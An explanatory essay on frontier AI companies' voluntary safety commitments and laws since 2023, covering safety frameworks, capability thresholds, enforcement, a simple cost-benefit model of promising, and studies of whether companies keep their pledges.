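# Why frontier AI companies make safety commitments, and whether asking for something different would change what they do

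## What have frontier AI companies promised, and who asked them to?

A frontier AI company trains models that are at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (which signed its earlier pledges as xAI). The group has no clear boundary, and Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia have signed some of the same documents. Since 2023 these companies have made many safety commitments, which are public statements that they will do something, or refrain from doing something, to reduce the risk from their models. The most important commitments concern severe harms, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, automating attacks on critical infrastructure, or escaping its developers' control.

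Companies made most of these statements after someone asked them to. Policy campaigners call such a request an "ask". Governments, campaigners and researchers have all made asks of the companies, and the companies make asks of governments. A company can sincerely want a law requiring a step that it is unwilling to take alone, because the law would bind its competitors too. One document can contain both a promise and an ask. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and, in the same passage, called on governments to require the same of its rivals.

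### The pledges in order

- July 2023: The Biden White House asked, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The fact sheet, archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), covers security testing before release, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and public reports on what each system can and cannot do.
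- September 2023: Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework, which is a company's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind brought out frameworks of their own within a year.
- May 2024: Britain and South Korea asked, at a summit in Seoul, and sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.
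- July 2025: The European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.
- September and December 2025: California enacted SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act, the first US state transparency laws for frontier AI. Such laws make companies publish safety information and report incidents without setting the level of safety they must reach, and they apply whether or not a company agrees.
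- September 2026: After a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Amodei made his pledge on 12 September. On 29 September President Trump obtained six signatures (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact that he called "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported.

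### From testing to thresholds

In the 2023 commitments, the companies promised to test their models but did not say what they would do if a test went badly. Within weeks, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023) that nothing in the text tied the results of red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) to the decision to release. They also noted that the commitments defined frontier models as those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which left out products already on sale. The Associated Press observed that the commitments called for third-party oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, carried by PBS, 2023).

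In the Seoul commitments, sixteen companies promised for the first time, at least on paper, that under some circumstances they would not build a model or system. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company commits to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, give examples, and describe in advance what it will do when a model reaches one. It continues developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

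The same text leaves companies a lot of discretion. They consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. They may withhold commercially sensitive information where publishing it would harm them more than it would benefit society, and their approaches "may evolve", provided they publish the reasons. Each company judges for itself whether it has exceeded its own limits, and the text sets no penalty for getting that wrong. Fortune (2024) objected at the time that the agreement had no legal weight. Several of the people who welcomed it seem to have agreed. In the British government's own press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the promise, and Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, called it a foundation for domestic regulation.

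METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that by December 2025 twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments and twelve had published a framework. It found conditions for halting a model's deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting its development in eight. The four frameworks without conditions for halting development were those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, all of which had committed at Seoul not to develop a model at all in extreme cases.

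### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks rest on conditional commitments, promises that take effect only if something happens. The trigger is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability in a model that calls for stronger safeguards. The one Anthropic called CBRN-3, in the version of its RSP that applied from May 2025 to February 2026, shows how the parts fit together. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

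The company starts from a threat model, a plausible story of how harm could happen. In this one, someone with ordinary scientific training and bad intentions uses the AI model as an expert tutor. The company derives its threshold from that story. An AI model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it.

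The next step is testing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, checked how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test will place a dangerous model below the threshold. This is difficult, and Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes to the RSP that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step.

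Once a model reaches the threshold, or the company can no longer rule out that it has, stronger safeguards become compulsory under the policy. Anthropic named this tier ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, and in October 2024 it described what it planned to build. Four layers would guard against misuse:

- checks on who gets access, with looser settings only for vetted partners;
- classifiers, small AI models that scan questions and answers in real time and can cut an answer off;
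- slower monitoring afterwards, in which a cheap model flags suspicious conversations for a stronger one to examine;
- a rapid-response procedure for "jailbreaks", the tricks users find to get round the other layers.

A parallel set of security measures would make the weights hard to steal, for instance by requiring a second employee's approval before anyone could access them. The last part of a framework covers what happens if the safeguards are not ready. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level may not go to customers until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches the "Critical" level must have safeguards in place even during development.

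Anthropic did put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counts this among the policy's real achievements, along with the spread of the idea to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and eventually the two state laws. So a framework can lead a company to build safeguards. It is less clear how much it constrains the company, because the company writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can amend the policy. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it conceded that ruling out that a model had reached a different threshold, for automating AI research, had come to depend on more subjective judgement than it would like. That same month it rewrote the whole policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when safety work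 fell too far behind, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

Small differences in wording also matter. OpenAI measures a model's help to a would-be weapon maker against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. On a natural reading, a Meta model that gives dangerous help does not reach the threshold if a competitor's model already gives the same help, so Meta's threshold depends on the behaviour of its least careful rival. An escape clause has a similar effect but is explicit. It lets a company relax a commitment, usually because a rival has not matched it. OpenAI added one to its framework in 2025.

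### What the asks demand, and who can enforce them

Most of what anyone has asked of frontier AI companies since 2023, through pledges and laws, can be grouped into six demands.

| Demand | Example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, as under SB 53 | California's attorney general, through the courts; for voluntary reports, only press and public |
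| Test | Security testing before release, as in the 2023 White House commitments | Nobody for the voluntary version; the European Commission where the AI Act requires it |
| Meet a standard | Keep risk below a threshold, as in the Seoul commitments | The company itself, unless a law makes it follow its own framework |
| Admit outsiders | Give evaluators access close to an employee's | The company, which can withdraw the access; the evaluators can publish but not compel |
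| Slow down | Limit the rate at which models improve | Nobody yet; an agreement among rivals would need government support |
| Seek permission | Obtain a government's approval before release | A regulator, if a legislature creates the power; the US Congress has not |

Enforcement requires someone who can notice a breach and someone who can penalize the company for it, and one party can seldom do both. A state attorney general can go to court but learns most of what happens inside a company from the company's own reports. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes a plan under which they see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and publish without its editorial control, but cannot stop a release.

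Anthropic distinguishes its voluntary commitments from what the law requires. Its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) lists two documents that overlap heavily: a Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53 and other rules, and the RSP, which "remains our voluntary safety policy". The state can sue Anthropic for breaching the framework, while the main consequence of breaching the RSP is embarrassment.

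In the bottom two rows of the table, the requests have lately come from companies themselves. In the second step of his September plan, Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to act together on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models without stopping it. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was proposing that legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that builds better AI, and pacing itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a politics scholar and historian of technology, doubted that the industry should be setting these terms at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei could be entirely sincere, but his own essay lends some support to that doubt, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would give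 developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Companies have also pressed governments to demand less. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 invites AI developers to let the government see their models early. It allows 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), counted the change as a victory for the industry's campaign against heavier oversight. The order does not give the government a release veto, the legal power to block or reverse the release of a model.

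The number of promises is a poor guide to how much anyone has changed a company's behaviour, because companies would have done some of what they promised anyway. In 2023 the seven companies promised to protect their model weights, which Ee and O'Brien describe as the core intellectual property behind an AI system, and which any sensible firm would guard for its own sake. They also promised to develop advanced AI to help address society's greatest challenges, which largely describes the business they were already in. The Seoul promise, by contrast, could require a company to hold back a model that it has spent heavily to build and that a rival may be about to match. Keeping that promise could be very expensive, and nobody outside the company can enforce it.

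## What does a company gain and lose by making a safety promise?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments gave up nothing on the day they signed, because a conditional commitment costs money only if its condition is met, which may take years or never happen. Any goodwill it earns arrives at once. So a promise can appeal even to a company that doubts it could afford to keep it. How much it appeals depends on what the company gains. A few of the gains are documented in statutes, but most are merely plausible.

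### Heading off a law, or helping to write it

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) why firms might restrain themselves before a law requires it. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so the people an industry harms will do it only if the law would add enough to what firms already do. Firms can therefore act first, restraining themselves just enough that a campaign isn't worthwhile.

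Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign to pass it would cost 3. If firms volunteer measures worth slightly more than 7, the law would add less than 3, so nobody campaigns. If the campaign has only an even chance of success, measures worth slightly more than 4 are enough, because half of the remaining benefit is less than the cost of the campaign. Firms therefore offer less when the threat of a law is weaker. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this idea on American factories' releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut releases more where the threat was greater. They also argued that under some conditions voluntary measures leave everyone better off, because nobody has to pay for a political fight.

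The theory applies imperfectly to AI. Neighbours can measure whether a factory has cut its emissions, but the public has to guess whether an AI company will keep its promise to hold back a future model. If people guess too generously, the industry can prevent a law by offering much less than it seems to.

The events of 12 September 2026 fit the theory fairly well. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call for slower development within nine hours. Congressional elections were 51 days away. Legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz thought that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms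 set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to benefit the companies they regulate.

Neither suspicion is proven. The timing is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the summer's hacking incidents frightened executives and legislators alike.

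There is better evidence that promises shape laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on safety frameworks, which companies had been writing for two years before either law passed. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that legislators could pass only something that worked with the industry's existing approach. As a result, the companies still decide most of what the frameworks contain. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written in early 2025, considers it normal and mostly healthy for voluntary commitments to become law. Airlines adopted voluntary safety standards that later became the foundation of federal aviation rules, and a voluntary trial gives lawmakers some evidence that a rule is workable. On either view, the companies that made the early promises gained a lot of influence over the laws that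 followed.

### Customers, staff and investors

A bank or a hospital might prefer an AI supplier with a reputation for caution, but the effect is hard to find in sales. Anthropic, the company that has promised most, took $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls this disappointing by the company's own standards and attributes it largely to the models, because users disliked several Anthropic releases while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If he is right, a few months of weaker products visibly slowed growth, and a reputation for safety did not make up the difference. Safety may still help to win particular contracts, but its effect cannot be separated in the revenue figures from that of everything else customers care about.

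Staff pressure has produced promises, though at Google it could not preserve one. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford also reports that Google took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, in 2021, dismissed employees who protested against it, and removed the promise early in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

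In a more recent case, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and publicly accused both companies of developing AI irresponsibly (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Four days later Amodei published his pledge to admit outside evaluators. The resignation clearly added to the public alarm, though Amodei may have been working on the plan for some time. A safety promise probably also helps a company hire researchers who worry about the technology, since they have several employers to choose from. But that is a guess about motives, and hiring would also depend on pay, computing power and the quality of colleagues.

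Promises that could cost investors money don't necessarily keep them from buying a company's shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Months before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to pay less for the stock. In November, investors bought $81.3 billion of it, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows.

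So the company's unusual duties did not deter investors, but there is no evidence in these numbers that investors paid extra for them either. Investors were buying into one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world, and a first-day jump mostly reflects how the banks priced the shares.

Disclosing a safety policy to investors in advance would also make a costly delay easier for managers to defend, because shareholders who had read the warning would find it harder to complain when a release was delayed. In its prospectus, the document that a company publishes before selling shares, Anthropic said that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. Risks of all kinds fill nearly a third of the document, more than the description of its business, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026). No company has yet had to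 test in court whether such a warning helps.

A company has less to gain from insurers. A credible safety policy might reduce the price of cover for ordinary failures, but it can't reduce the price of catastrophe cover if no insurer can provide it. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

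Most of these gains depend on a good general reputation, which is valuable only if someone is paying attention. Wildeford argues that commitments create reputational stakes that companies take seriously, provided governments and the public keep watching. He was writing from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, around which Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all released frameworks, and Google DeepMind updated its own. Companies evidently care about having something to show when there is an audience, but they can care less about what it contains. Gallagher notes that xAI's document from that month consisted largely of placeholders, and that the fuller version arrived in August, six months after the deadline xAI had set itself.

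### What keeping a promise costs

Delay is the best-documented drawback. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the weights (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). A month is a long time in a market where one rival's good release can lead to a weak quarter. But the delay partly served Anthropic's own commercial interest, because a thief who copied the weights would have the product. It is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will accept a delay than that it will accept one purely for the public's sake.

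Safety work also takes computing power, which companies need to test models, run the classifiers that screen conversations, and do research that may never lead to a product. Outsiders can't easily tell how much they now spend on computing for safety. A pause in training would add to the expense, because Anthropic would still owe what it has committed to pay for computing capacity, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. It could use some of the idle machines to serve customers, so it would lose less than the full amount.

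The clearest example of lost business comes from Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, a category that included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Beyond the federal ban, Anthropic warned investors that other customers could delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

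Ordinary users may also lose features. A filter strict enough to stop a would-be poisoner will sometimes block a legitimate chemist, who can then switch to a competitor. This surely happens, but it is unclear whether it happens often enough to matter commercially.

Finally, a promise can expose a company to legal action. If a statement that investors relied on turns out to be false, it may become evidence against the company, and courts can consider common industry practice when deciding what counts as reasonable care. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its published framework can be fined, but Gallagher points out that the maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the fine alone can hardly deter a company of its size. Lawyers may worry more about the lawsuits and investigations that could follow a proven breach, though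 these remain mostly hypothetical.

### A simple model of promising

These gains and costs fit into a small calculation. Say that making a promise brings a company a benefit B. With probability q, the condition in the promise comes about, for instance because a model crosses a capability threshold. The company must then choose between keeping the promise, at a cost c, and breaking it, at a cost r in lost reputation, fines and anything else that follows. It will pick whichever is cheaper. Looking ahead, it therefore expects the promise to cost q times the smaller of c and r, and it makes the promise only if B is larger than that:

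B > q × min(c, r)

The figures below are made up, in arbitrary units, with B = 10 and q = 0.2 throughout.

| Situation | Cost of keeping (c) | Cost of breaking (r) | Expected cost of promising | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 100 | 20 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | Promises, then breaks the promise when its condition comes about |
| Heavy penalty | 100 | 150 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Makes no promise |
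| Heavy penalty, and rivals bear the same burden | 40 | 150 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | Promises and keeps the promise |

With a weak penalty, the company gains 10 by making the promise and expects to lose 4 by breaking it, so it makes the promise knowing that it will not keep it. A campaigner might respond by raising the penalty to 150. Breaking the promise would then be worse than keeping it, but the company would expect to lose 20 by keeping it and gain only 10, so it would make no promise.

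While c stays at 100, no penalty can get the company to both make the promise and keep it. If the penalty is below 50, the company promises and later breaks its word, and if it is above 50, the company stays silent. The company makes and keeps the promise only if qc is less than B and c is less than r. The first condition doesn't depend on the penalty, so meeting it requires making the promise more rewarding or less costly to keep. In the bottom row of the table, c is only 40 because competitors have to slow down too (how companies might arrange that is a large subject of its own). The penalty still matters there, because if r went back to 20, the company would again promise and then break its word.

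Penalties alone can therefore lead companies to say nothing, which may not always be worse than making a false promise. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's terms, the public may drop a campaign for a law because of a false promise, but has a reason to continue if a company refuses to promise anything. However, outsiders have no standard to hold a silent company to, and perhaps no information about its testing.

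A company might not welcome the arrangement in the bottom row either, because it comes out 2 ahead there, compared with 6 when it can make a promise and break it with little penalty. It would need another reason to prefer being bound, such as sincere concern about the risk or a wish to see its rivals restrained.

Real companies have options that the table leaves out. They write their own promises, so they can respond to a heavier penalty by setting the threshold so high that an AI model will rarely reach it. If q falls to 0.05, then even with c at 100 and r at 150 the expected cost is only 5, and the company promises in good faith something it will probably never have to do. Companies can also put less in writing. Gallagher describes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which California can enforce, as much thinner than the voluntary RSP, with tiers of risk but no binding measures.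 This resembles the heavy-penalty case, except that the fine is small. Perhaps Anthropic was more worried about the other legal consequences of a breach, or perhaps it wanted to stay free to revise its policy, but we can't tell which from the model.

A company that tests its own models can also avoid keeping a promise by deciding that the condition that triggers it has not been met. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's RSP, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But the pressure would be greatest when keeping the promise and openly breaking it would both hurt the company, so a heavier penalty for open breach could make self-serving test results more tempting.

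Some safety promises depend on rivals. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

### Do only profit-maximizers stay at the frontier?

The model assumes that a company acts only on its calculation of gains and losses, and some critics think this is about right. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that frontier AI companies would have to put profit first whatever their founders intended. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and very large investors can pay for it. In their view, these backers need a return, so they will hesitate to spend billions on a model that its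 developer might keep off the market for altruistic reasons when they could fund a less scrupulous developer. A company that put safety ahead of profit would therefore lose its money and computing power, and with them its place at the frontier.

If this is correct, a safety framework or an unusual corporate charter will last only until it gets in the way. Hermle and Leicht expected companies to discard such policies easily "once they become inconvenient", a phrase Gallagher quoted after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Their view had a precedent in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, and within days he was back in charge. The board's formal authority over the company gave it little power against the people who controlled the computers and the researchers who might leave.

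They expected profit and safety to conflict where caution would mean giving up a lead. Safety can also be profitable, because a reliable model is usually a better product and an accident can cost a company a fortune.

Anthropic has attracted investors without giving them control, which is evidence against the view that investors must have it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on the cover that a special share gives the company's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. People who bought shares in November knew they could not vote out the management for being too careful, and they still bought a record amount.

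Control by founders does not guarantee restraint, though. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves AI, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Founders who believe that will race without pressure from shareholders. He also notes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. The company's duty to balance profit against the public good allows it to make a decision that reduces profit, but does not require it to. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Nobody can answer that yet, because Anthropic has been a listed company for only a few weeks.

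A company can also face financial pressure that doesn't come through votes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion in hand and positive cash flow in the first half of the year, which makes it more independent than Hermle and Leicht seem to have imagined a company of this kind would be. But its computing commitments are about six times its cash, so it will have to earn or raise the rest, and for that it needs models that people want to buy.

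Staff can push for or against restraint. In 2023 the prospect of OpenAI's employees leaving for Microsoft helped defeat a board that had tried to restrain the company's leadership. In 2026 a single resignation contributed to the industry's most public reconsideration yet of how fast to develop AI. Anthropic is giving its employees a special class of stock with votes on limited matters. This may help a determined workforce defend a promise, but many employees own shares, which gives them financial interests much like those of outside investors.

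OpenAI's decision to put off its IPO looks at first like the best counterexample. On 11 September 2026 Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and he ruled out an IPO in 2026. Ma reports that an offering could have valued OpenAI at $1 trillion, and a profit-maximizer would not normally turn down that kind of money to work on safety. Altman also defended the company's awkward split between nonprofit and for-profit entities, saying OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

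But OpenAI had been leaning towards a delay since June, according to a New York Times report that Ma cites, because markets were choppy and SpaceX's shares had jumped after its own IPO and then tumbled. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepted that the safety fears were valid but wondered whether apocalyptic dangers were easier to talk about than present concerns. She added that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and were still waiting for a way to cash out. Anthropic's success in November suggests that OpenAI might have raised a great deal that autumn, so the delay may well have been expensive. But Altman could not have known that in September, and OpenAI only postponed the offering. The decision is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI would hold back a model.

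Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder for Hermle and Leicht to explain. The company gave up federal business and risked other sales to defend two restrictions, and it stayed at the frontier. No behaviour could count against their theory if every sacrifice, including this one, were treated as a long-term investment in reputation. It seems more reasonable to conclude that a successful company can, to some extent, put other things ahead of profit. It can absorb the loss of one customer or a month of training. An open-ended pause while competitors continue would be a far greater loss, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to make one.

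## Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

The White House commitments of 2023 are the easiest to check, because nearly all of them took effect immediately. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The commitments include no test of whether a company has complied, so the researchers built one. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the document's own wording. Red-teaming, for instance, became three questions: whether the company tests its own models, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the testing covers every risk on the White House's list. A company earned a point only if it had published the evidence itself by the end of 2024. Leaks, press reports and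 outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had had only five months to meet its commitments. The scores varied even more between commitments.

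| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and audio | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and passed automatically; the rest averaged 84% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All sixteen described capabilities; five published safety evaluations |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Two showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority |
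| Share information about risks | 53% | Two shared non-public information with the US government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Two covered every risk on the list |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

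(The last row has two averages because Wang and colleagues give Palantir zero in their text and full marks in their table.)

### Do companies keep the promises that pay?

Some of this fits the suspicion that companies do whatever is easy or profitable. Every company described what its models can do, which also advertises them. Fewer than a third published safety evaluations, which takes work and may be embarrassing. Giving the government confidential information wins no customers, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had done it, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

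The two lowest scores, for securing model weights and for offering bounties to outsiders who report flaws, fit less well. Companies have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, and bounties are cheap by this industry's standards. The score for weights is probably low because explaining defences helps thieves, and because some signatories hardly develop models at all. A zero there may mean only that the company said nothing. Secrecy doesn't explain the low score for bounties, because a company has to publicise a bounty to get reports. Companies may be reluctant to offer bounties because they invite outsiders to look for embarrassing behaviour. Wang and colleagues connect the low score with earlier research, which found that company policies left outside testers unsure whether they might face legal action.

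The scores also depend heavily on who signed and when. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' safety association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven's usual practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done anyway.

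The researchers graded generously in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. But the researchers also rejected some of the companies' claims. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted this only as public reporting. They also rejected Salesforce's bounty programme because the company hadn't specified that it covered AI.

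Most importantly, the 2023 document contains hardly any promises that would hurt a company to keep, so the study could not test whether companies keep such promises. OpenAI's 83% is therefore compatible with the prediction that a company will break a promise once keeping it would hurt the company more than breaking it.

### Promises that nobody can break

The most demanding promises are in the safety frameworks, which are often worded so that compliance is impossible to judge. A company can break a promise only if some event that outsiders could observe would count as a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) traces how two companies removed such events from their frameworks when they revised them.

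In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. The August version changed this to "may" notify, so xAI can now comply without notifying anyone. Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version of its framework kept "substantially" but dropped the number and the dates. Measuring a doubling would have been hard, but people could at least have argued about the figures.

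In the simple calculation of gains and losses, vague wording reduces r, what a company loses by breaking a promise, to almost nothing, because nobody can prove the promise was broken. The company still benefits from having made the promise. It may even sincerely believe it is keeping a promise that its critics are certain it has broken.

Companies have respectable reasons to be vague. They are writing rules for models that don't exist yet, and a precise threshold in the wrong place could force a pointless delay or miss a real danger. Precision also creates legal exposure. But that exposure makes a commitment credible, and several companies have shown that they can be more specific when they choose.

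Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, tried to measure how specific companies' safety frameworks are. They compared twelve frameworks with 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and governing that work. Scores run from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

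These scores measure what companies have promised, so a company could score well and still ignore its framework. They are also low by design, since the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies have already written. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, using the same weights. A company that adopted all these practices would score 54%, three times the median.

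Many of the practices behind that figure are mundane. G42 promises annual external audits. Naver promises to test its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Nvidia promises regular safety drills, and a committee of OpenAI's board oversees management's safety decisions. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Appointing a risk officer, for example, requires no scientific breakthrough. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices would score only 39%, probably because nobody yet has a good method for measuring the risk of catastrophe or deciding how much of it to accept.

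Some of the best commitments may be easy for the companies that made them. Sixteen of the 65 top scores came from outside the five leading developers, and a company far from the frontier risks little by promising to be strict with very dangerous models. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

### Late, missing and rewritten promises

The Seoul signatories made one promise that anyone can check, which was to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not done so by the time of their study: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. In July 2026, more than two years after the summit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish one.

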